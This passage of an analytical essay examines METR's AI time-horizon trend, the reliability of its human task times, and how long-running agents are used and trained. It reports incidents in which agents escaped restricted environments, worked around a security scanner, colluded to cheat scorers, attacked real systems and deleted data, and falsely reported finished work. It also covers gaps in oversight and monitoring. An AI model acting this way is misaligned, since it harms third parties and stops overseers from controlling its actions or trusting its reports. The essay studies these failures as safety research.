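METR also timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task times came from an expert's judgement, because too few people had succeeded or the measurements were unusable. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are estimates. The part of the chart that matters most for week-long work therefore depends mostly on estimates of how long people would need.

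*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) measured how much errors in METR's human task times affect its results. Treating those times as uncertain made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. If METR's times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours could be 5 or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

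An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the growth trend. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Strong people finish faster, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and the real growth would be faster than METR reports. Testing this would require more of METR's data.

Two other corrections roughly cancel. METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that noise in the human times inflates the best models' horizons, and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. The likely reason is that some tasks have the longest recorded times only because somebody overestimated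 them, so a model that solves one gets credit for a longer task than it completed. METR also tried leaving out the 15% of its tasks that are public, since they might have been in models' training data. Most horizons barely moved, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. METR traced the drop to high scores on one group of public tasks and thought those scores were legitimate.

Cheating causes the largest uncertainty. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, passing four honestly, passing five by cheating and failing one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the scorer excludes the cheated runs, and 90% if they count as passes. Each choice has some merit, because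 a cheated run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. On METR's curve, such a difference in success rates becomes a very large difference in hours, because the agent's chances of success fall slowly as tasks lengthen.

Those two readings differ by a factor of about 25, which is between four and five doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the November rate. The problem also grows as agents improve, if long tasks offer more ways to cheat and fewer chances for a reviewer to notice. In *SpecBench*, the gap between visible scores and real success similarly widened with the number of steps.

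### Work inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier. It found that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a test checks it. METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of what an experienced professional does in a day.

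Companies have begun to publish their own figures. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. Three days later, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimated the size of this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work and compared them at the 80% success level.

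METR hasn't measured every recent model, so forecasters often estimate the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Naam found that, for the same models, this method gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google, so the estimates from the index would be around nine hours and six hours. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which raised the ratios to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The gap at OpenAI has also been widening, because its internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations.

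The comparison is with extrapolations that others made from METR's chart. METR had warned in May that it could not trust readings above 16 hours, and 26.7 hours at 80% success is well above that. The conversion would also be wrong if scores on the index and performance on METR's tasks no longer rise together.

Impossible jobs could account for much of the difference, an objection Naam discusses. METR removes a task when it finds faulty instructions or scoring, but nobody removes from the data an employee's request that depends on a file that no longer exists. Suppose one job in ten is impossible and an agent matches GPT-5's curve exactly on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, it has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 25 minutes to about 11. If nearly one job in five were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of 33, which is Naam's entire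 gap for OpenAI. If one in five were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible jobs than the 80% horizon. If nearly one job in five were impossible, the 50% horizon on the same curve would drop only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a quarter. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore be a better test of whether agents are really so much weaker at everyday work, or whether they fail a fixed share of everyday requests regardless of length. The 80% figure still matters to an employer, who has to deal with the failures in either case.

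Staff also choose which jobs to give to a model. If they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the internal horizon will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had the longest horizons that METR measured in the first half of 2026, and some critics answered that the company may simply be far ahead.

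In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models for Epoch AI on tasks from its staff's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which forecasters convert into METR hours. This suggests that better models alone are not enough to meet that standard.

### Tasks that need judgment

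One explanation for these gaps is that developers have trained hardest on work that software can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and in programming and mathematics a computer can supply one immediately. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects, but doubted that progress has sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this comparison, so it could have missed a change.

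METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks over ten working days before the model's release in September. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, where no test can show that an answer is right. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and a single task length in hours would have been poor evidence of that.

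Newsroom America describes two tests of judgment in the November results. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, but Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In the second, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

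A model can finish a checkable task that takes a person about a work week and still fall short on work that no automatic test can score. The time a task takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty among METR's software tasks, but not in some other areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where human time poorly predicted AI success, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of paid work.

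The time horizon on checkable tasks thus measures progress on the kind of work where outcome reward is easiest to apply. Outcome reward is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, because the result may take months to arrive. A developer training an agent for this would have to reward someone's judgement of the choice instead. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. METR now has too few such tasks to fit a trend, so there is still no doubling time for hard-to-verify work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November results, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

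## What long-running agents are used for and how they behave

METR's tasks measure what agents can finish in a test, but customers choose what work to give them. The assistants companies sold to consumers in late 2026 mostly ran errands.

### Errands and standing orders

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Subscribers paying $100 a month got access first, and those paying $20 a month got it in December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI tests the models behind Dots on LifeVal, a set of chores such as booking a class, ordering groceries and getting off email lists.

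*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early review by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, who tried a Dot on office work. The agent turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Its most complex task was helping with an insurance broker's form, for which it found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. That task might take a person an hour or two, and Newton could judge each result as soon as it arrived.

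Meta had launched a rival, Muse, three weeks earlier. Meta sells it for the same errands and for turning "long-term goals into action plans". ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives a year-long exercise plan and a new business as examples. More than 10 million people were using Muse by late October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of the people who had set it up used it every day (Syzov, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026, in Ukrainian). He named shopping and personal jobs in email and calendars as popular uses.

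OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants, called Dots, that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Although this responsibility lasts for weeks, the agent doesn't have to plan that far ahead. It can compare each day's price with a record of what the user paid, and its actions don't affect later prices. An agent trained with γ = 0, so that only the current check counted, could therefore learn this task as well as one trained on the whole month.

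The year-long exercise plan is the opposite case. An agent can write one in a minute, but the plan is good only if the user is fitter a year later. A developer who wants better plans could have someone score each one by its probable effects, which could lengthen the model's goal horizon, as with the page of advice on managing a forest.

Growing a business is the use that most clearly calls for an agent that looks far ahead. OpenAI's list includes a Dot that helps build a website for a side business and then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. Suppose the agent can either send 500 unsolicited messages or write carefully to ten firms. The messages would bring in two customers this week but annoy 50 people who might have bought later, while the firms would take three months to decide. The messages are the better choice if only this week's sales count. A user who prefers the careful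 approach needs an agent that values sales three months away, or has to recognise that this approach is better and ask for it. Hourly review, as in the payroll project, would work, but few people paying $20 a month will want to do it. Dots also look for ways to help before the user asks, so the user no longer sets every target.

Cost pushes consumer agents towards short jobs. OpenAI described Dots as "compute-heavy" and now sends many of their tasks to cheaper models. It says one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, does the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and earn money by taking a cut of their purchases.

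### Coding agents and the people watching them

People give coding agents longer tasks. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need to do the tasks users give Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, 80.6% of users had made at least one request that would take a person an estimated half an hour or more, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour. The share asking for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, from a low base. Because one request is enough to count, the figures measure how many users have tried long tasks, not how long a typical task is.

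Daily running times can be very long because people often run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a blogger's summary of OpenAI's data, reports that the median OpenAI worker ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day in June, while a worker at the 99th percentile ran it for 71 hours a day. Reaching 71 hours takes at least three agents working around the clock, or nine working for eight hours. More than a quarter of OpenAI's workers regularly oversaw five or more agents at once, and only about a tenth ran one at a time.

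OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the same kind of total for the company's research staff. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours per eight-hour day. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents for about six hours each. The total doesn't show how long any agent worked without a person stepping in.

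OpenAI also measured human intervention directly by having an AI classifier read the sessions. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been for convenience, but OpenAI concludes that agents need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring experiments had grown too, while high-level planning was still a minimal share. People set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

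Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That fits the short horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work.

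Much of what looks like day-long autonomous work is a series of shorter stretches, with a person stepping in between them. This doesn't require an agent with its own aims for next month. But the person is a bottleneck. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes heavy users who feel "mentally fried" from supervising several agents at once. If someone runs five agents and each stops every half hour with a question, a question arrives every six minutes on average. If each agent can work for four hours between questions, one arrives every 48 minutes. Users therefore have a reason to want longer stretches, even if they never ask for an agent that plans beyond the job.

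Freelance work shows how much agents can do without those interruptions. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

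An agent has to stay on course for a whole project to score on this index, but nothing that happens after delivery affects its score. The index therefore measures persistence within a job but leaves out repeat business, which rewards freelancers for foresight. If an agent cut corners in ways no client would notice for a month, its score would not change, while a human freelancer might lose the client.

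OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike an intern, who can work from somebody else's priorities, a researcher who chooses what to study has to look months ahead, and that job is much harder to break into short supervised pieces.

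### A model trained to keep going

OpenAI's July 2026 report describes in detail how a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods behaves. OpenAI's staff had limited, monitored access to the model. It had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had difficulties when it also gave the model open-ended problems in AI research.

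One of these problems was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's internal Slack channels, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. This was when it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task when they faced the same barrier.

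OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced in another company's test. The action took an agent an hour and had effects that nobody could undo, although the agent had no apparent aim beyond submitting its result.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' privately submitted solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it. This is serious misconduct, but the model hid the workaround only from the scanner and told the user about it in both its comments and its written reasoning.

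The company's existing tests had caught none of this. OpenAI had designed them for models that work over shorter periods, and a short test gives a persistent model few chances to go wrong. If a model had a 5% chance each hour of finding and using a weakness, it would do so in 5% of one-hour tests but in 64% of 20-hour jobs. OpenAI's safety controls also checked one action at a time, so in the second case each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

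OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, so it trained the model to retain them, and the model then stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Users can also see more of what the agent has done.

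OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers its user was running and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access. It didn't report how many sessions or failures there were, so outsiders can't tell how common this behaviour was.

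The finding about forgotten instructions matters for myopia because it means part of the problem was a lack of ability. When an agent breaks a rule it has forgotten, that doesn't show what it values. But forgetting can't explain the second case, where the model knew what the scanner was for.

That case also shows a weakness in approving work step by step, since a reviewer who judged each action by itself might have approved the whole sequence. Unlike MONA training, training on final outcomes gives an agent an incentive to assemble such a sequence, even if a reviewer watches each step.

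OpenAI published the report on 20 July, saying it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it shut down the service that ran its training environments because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The two can be consistent because the statement about safeguards covered only one model in limited use.

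### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The compromise was part of a larger incident, which METR and Redwood Research investigated using about 1,300 agent transcripts from OpenAI, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden "flag". About 1,200 of them, each supposedly isolated, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task.

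The agents then worried that the scorer would reject a flag they had plainly obtained by cheating. They got this mistaken idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym. It led to days of joint work on making cheated results look honest, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or shared computers and passwords.

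This is plain reward-seeking, because the agents cared about passing the tasks and lost sight of the skill the tasks were meant to exercise. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

A goal horizon of one episode is enough to explain how most of the agents behaved. An agent that expects to be scored within days benefits from learning how the scorer works. But some agents did things that an agent seeking reward only within its own episode would not do. A few ended their own runs on purpose because submitting would reveal something about the scorer to what the agents called the "collective". The agent that started the message board passed its work on to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that second agent then organised much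 of the cheating research.

How much we can learn from these sacrifices depends on how much the agents give up. Suppose an agent has decided that it can't solve its task honestly and estimates its remaining chance of passing at 2%. By ending its run, it gives up 0.02 expected passes. If the information raises the chances of 1,200 other agents by one percentage point each, they gain 12 expected passes in total. The agent should then make the sacrifice if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/600 of its own. A very faint concern for other copies would be enough, and so would a habit of going along with reasonable requests from colleagues, which a language model could easily have picked up from human writing.

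Training may have strengthened the habit. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May. If an agent read a useful message and then passed its task, training would reinforce reading the board. Posting helps only other agents, so training on separate episodes should not reward it directly. But if an agent both read the board and posted to it, a method such as GRPO could reinforce the posts along with everything else in a successful attempt. If this guess is right, ordinary outcome reward could make agents behave as if they cared about one another's episodes.

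The investigators attribute most of the activity to a "highly-persistent internal model" and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt doesn't say whether the internal model is the one in OpenAI's July report. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

### Recklessness at Anthropic

Agents built by Anthropic also broke into real systems, but each worked alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents involving seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every one, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

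In July Anthropic attributed the incidents to that mistake, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it regretted relying on what the models said they believed. Since July it had restarted the runs from various points, edited the evidence the model saw and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The table covers the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

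| Model | What it did | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real security company's database | Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete copy, and broke into outside accounts; stopped when it saw its error | On most re-runs it carried on, so stopping may have been luck |
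| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise; downloaded user data and deleted records | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

Anthropic concluded that the models recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that excused their actions. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so working on the task seems to have distorted the models' reasoning.

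In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. More training aimed at alignment reduced it.

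Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some runs the models tried to stop. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's conclusion would have stronger support if METR reached it too.

Anthropic's change of mind is also a reason for caution about the Hugging Face findings, since METR and Redwood Research inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. An agent that writes "I need to learn how the scorer works" may be giving an excuse for carrying on, as Mythos 5 did when it wrote that the internet was simulated. But the agents' behavior supports the stated motive, because they spent days on experiments that would have been useless for any other purpose.

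### How far ahead the agents were looking

The motives that investigators identified all concern the task at hand or a score due within days. This fits Shah's default prediction of a model that takes any chance to score well before its episode ends. It doesn't fit a schemer very well, since a schemer would have had good reason not to attack real companies in a test whose records its developers would keep.

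Investigators only examine agents that do something conspicuous. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and looked for signs of internet access. It would have missed a model that behaved well throughout because it was waiting for a later opportunity. The incidents are therefore fair evidence about the agents involved but very weak evidence that no deployed model has a longer goal horizon.

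There is slight evidence that Mythos 5 considered who might read its answers. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, believing that no outside observer would see the answer made it more willing to admit that it might have done harm. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 cheated less after being told that a human would review their work. A model that cares about a later reader has a slightly longer horizon than one that cares about the score, though a model could instead have learned to give guarded answers in public settings.

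Recklessness only partly resembles myopia. A reckless agent behaves much like one that presses the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, but the harm from pressing the button comes later, whereas the security company's loss came during the run, and Mythos 5 still gave it little weight. These agents lacked concern for anything outside the task, whenever it happened, and changing the length of their goal horizon wouldn't give them that concern.

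An agent with a short goal horizon can still do a lot of damage. One agent with no apparent aim beyond its exercise got into a real company's database in a single run. Runs of at most 34 hours have already caused real harm, and customers who want fewer interruptions are asking for longer runs.

Even a myopic model could learn some kinds of deception. In September, OpenAI said it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A false report that a job is finished succeeds as soon as the user believes it, so a model could learn to make one even if training never rewarded it for anything beyond the next reply.

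## How long training on short episodes can last

The runs that Anthropic examined lasted at most 34 hours, and a developer could fit episodes of that length into an ordinary training schedule. Episodes of several weeks would be much harder to fit. How soon developers might need them depends on how fast tasks get longer and whether training episodes have to get longer too.

### From a working week to a working year

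The starting point is a work week, the figure that Faisal relays for GPT-6 Astra. Taking it as 40 hours on 20 November 2026, the day Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results, the number of months until agents can do tasks of h hours is

m = d · log₂(h / 40)

where d is the doubling time in months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.64.

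| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November rate) | July 2027 | about August 2028 |
| 3.6 months until the end of 2027, then 7 | July 2027 | February 2029 |
| 7 months (METR's rate since 2019) | February 2028 | March 2030 |

The middle row follows a prediction in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. The post attributed much of the recent speed-up to companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power this way can raise the share tenfold only twice, and after that it can only add more by increasing its total computing power. METR's November rate shows no slowdown, though it was measured on new tasks. The post also estimated that models would reach time horizons of about six months in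 early 2028 if the fast pace continued. The top row reaches 1,000 hours, half a working year, in April 2028.

The choice of rate affects the dates more than the starting point does. If every horizon on METR's chart were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates would move by about four months at the faster rate and about eight at the slower one. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one moves the date of a working-year horizon by 19 months.

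Growth may not stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would give very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from the chart, but it also means we would get little warning of one from the chart.

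These dates apply to work that software can check. On the jobs that companies give their own agents, horizons start much shorter. Naam compared the horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those in AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, and found the forecast more than 100 times too high for both. OpenAI's adjusted horizon is 16 minutes at 80% success, almost 13 doublings short of a working year. Agents would reach a working year in autumn 2030 at the faster rate and in spring 2034 at the slower one. The company data include impossible jobs, which may exaggerate this delay.

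The 50% horizon is the more useful figure for training, because a model learns most from a pass-or-fail score when it is equally likely to pass or fail. Developers who train on final results therefore have a reason to choose tasks near that horizon.

### How long the agent would actually run

A task that takes a person a year can take an agent less time. Agents are already several times faster than people on METR's tasks, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up less. If agents are five times faster, a task that takes a person a working week takes an agent eight hours. A working month becomes 33 hours, and a working year becomes 400 hours, or about 17 days without a break.

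Shah guessed that reinforcement learning episodes would last a week or a month at most. At five times human speed, an agent could do 840 hours of human work in a week and 3,600 in 30 days. On the faster trend, agents would reach 840-hour tasks in March 2028 and 3,600-hour tasks at the end of October 2028. On the slower trend, they would reach them in June 2029 and September 2030. So even if every episode had to be as long as the task it trains for, Shah's upper limit could hold for another two to four years.

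The factor of five is an assumption, and nobody has measured it on year-long tasks. It may rise. Song (2026), in *GPT-6踩了脚刹车* ("GPT-6 hit the brakes"), a Chinese article on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model completes tasks on a computer in about 47% less time than its predecessor. A similar reduction here would raise the factor from five to a little over nine, and a year's work would take nine days. But some work doesn't speed up. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 hours go on waiting for experiments to finish or for people to reply. At a factor of five, the agent does the other 1,500 hours of work in 300, so the whole job takes 800 hours, or 33 days, which is more than a month.

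The training schedule would probably become a problem before Shah's limit did. The AppWorld run in *Explore More, Drift Less* made 90 updates to its model. If each update had to wait for an eight-hour episode, 90 updates would take 30 days. With 33-hour episodes they would take four months, and with 17-day episodes more than four years. Developers can shorten the schedule by overlapping episodes or by learning from slices of them, as OpenAI Five did. But the final score of a 17-day attempt still arrives 17 days after the attempt began, by which time the model has changed. Long tasks would also use many more tokens. At Ord's rate of a million tokens for a 90-minute task, a year-long task would use 1.3 billion, so three attempts would use more than the whole AppWorld run.

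### Whether episodes have to grow with tasks

METR's trend fits at least three accounts of how agents get better at long tasks, and they lead to different futures for myopic training.

In the first account, agents learn to do long tasks only by practising on long tasks, so episodes must grow. This predicts that training episodes will lengthen by about the same factor as tasks, that agents will do badly on tasks much longer than any they trained on, and that the trend will slow as episodes become too expensive. Several results in earlier sections are consistent with this account. OpenAI Five and *KLong*'s agents did better with longer horizons, and command-line agents trained at the shortest horizon gave up too soon. OpenAI's long-running model also followed its instructions less well in long runs until OpenAI trained it to retain them. If this account is right, the optimisation horizon will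 grow about tenfold a year at METR's November rate. Episodes would still end, but by late 2028 they would last weeks, and few people would call that training myopic.

**Skills may also carry over** to longer tasks. An agent that learns to notice and repair its mistakes in a one-hour job may do the same in a 40-hour job. Tasks would then keep getting longer while episodes stayed about the same length, and performance would fall off gradually beyond the trained length. The published episodes are some evidence for this, since they are far shorter than Ord's estimate for a 90-minute task, though the leading laboratories may train on much longer episodes. Better memory tools should also help. According to Song, GPT-6 Astra can save notes during a long task and search its earlier conversations and tool outputs, which makes each stretch of a long job more like a short one. But not everything a model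 learned has to carry over equally well. In OpenAI's long runs, persistence seems to have carried over better than obedience to the rules.

If skills carry over from short episodes to long tasks, developers could keep training on short episodes, but the episode length would be weaker evidence about the model's goals. Suppose an agent trained only on eight-hour episodes takes on a 17-day job. On the second day, it works towards a result 15 days away, much further ahead than any result that training credited to an action, so its goal horizon on that job is longer than its optimisation horizon. This could be harmless, since the agent may just be doing what a competent worker would do next. But its developer could no longer argue that short training had kept its goals short, because the agent's success would be evidence that training on short episodes can produce longer-term behaviour.

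Finally, people or other agents may **split long jobs** into short ones and judge each piece separately. The length of each agent's assignment would then level off, while the number of agents and hand-offs would grow. Splitting jobs into independent short tasks can't explain METR's trend, because METR doesn't count a batch of separate short tasks as a long one. But a job can also be a sequence of pieces that each depend on the one before, as in the payroll project. OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this when they step in partway through tasks of four to eight hours.

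METR (2026) found a reason to keep a person in that role when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's June release. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A manager who divides up a project makes these choices, so a model with this weakness could still do many of the pieces.

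Splitting a long project into short pieces depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose a year-long project is split into 50 week-long pieces, an agent gets each piece right half the time, and a reviewer sends back every failure they notice. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, 9% of the accepted pieces are faulty, and the chance that all 50 are sound is less than 1%. If the reviewer misses only one in a hundred, the chance rises to 61%. Real projects do better because later work exposes earlier faults, but then someone has to redo the pieces built on them.

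Of the three accounts, splitting best describes how companies now get agents to complete long projects. Carry-over probably explains part of METR's trend, but nobody outside the leading laboratories can say how much, because the laboratories don't publish their episode lengths. Growing episodes can't be ruled out either, since a work-week task takes only about eight hours to run and a laboratory could already be training on episodes of that length. The accounts will be easier to tell apart by 2028, when the growing-episodes account predicts episodes of more than two weeks and the others don't.

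Splitting long tasks into pieces is the only approach that offers much hope of keeping both the training episodes and the model's goals short, and only if the reviewer judges each piece without waiting to see what it leads to, as in MONA. Even then, a reviewer who considers later consequences can teach the model to consider them too.

### What staying short would cost

The effect of keeping episodes short differs greatly between the accounts. Suppose a developer limits episodes to one day, in which an agent working at five times human speed can do 120 hours of human work. On the faster trend, the best agents pass that length in May 2027, and by August 2028 a rival without a limit has agents that do 2,000-hour tasks. If episodes have to grow for agents to learn longer tasks, the cautious developer's agents are still at 120 hours, about a seventeenth as long. If skills from short episodes carry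 over to longer tasks, the limit makes almost no difference. If the developer splits the work, it needs about 17 pieces for each year-long job, with a review after each piece.

The stakes are highest in AI research, where a developer's own agents help build its next model. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If all of that gain depended on agents trained on long episodes, a developer that gave them up would need two years to make the progress a rival makes in one. The real delay would surely be shorter, because most of the research agents described in public work for hours and people can redirect them. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the report, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the gain comes from long tasks.

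Some people inside these companies would like to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same. OpenAI wrote that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. By March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, the best agents will be doing tasks that take a person about five months if progress continues at METR's November rate.

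OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning before it released GPT-6 Astra shows that a leading developer can stop for safety. Song reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and add monitoring and alignment tests, and that its largest reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced this. But even if the trend had stopped for those two weeks, the loss would have been only about 9% of task length at the November rate. If episodes have to grow, the loss from a permanent limit on their length would increase every month.

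Developers should lose less by keeping episodes short when the work is hard to check, because outcome rewards are hard to use there anyway. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to choose products that will sell well next year. Running the agent faster doesn't bring next year's sales any sooner, so one round of training on real results would take a year. The developer has to use a forecast of those results instead, and can then reward each decision immediately. This makes a short optimisation horizon the practical choice whether or not the developer cares about safety. The pressure for long episodes is therefore strongest in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found the recent speed-up.

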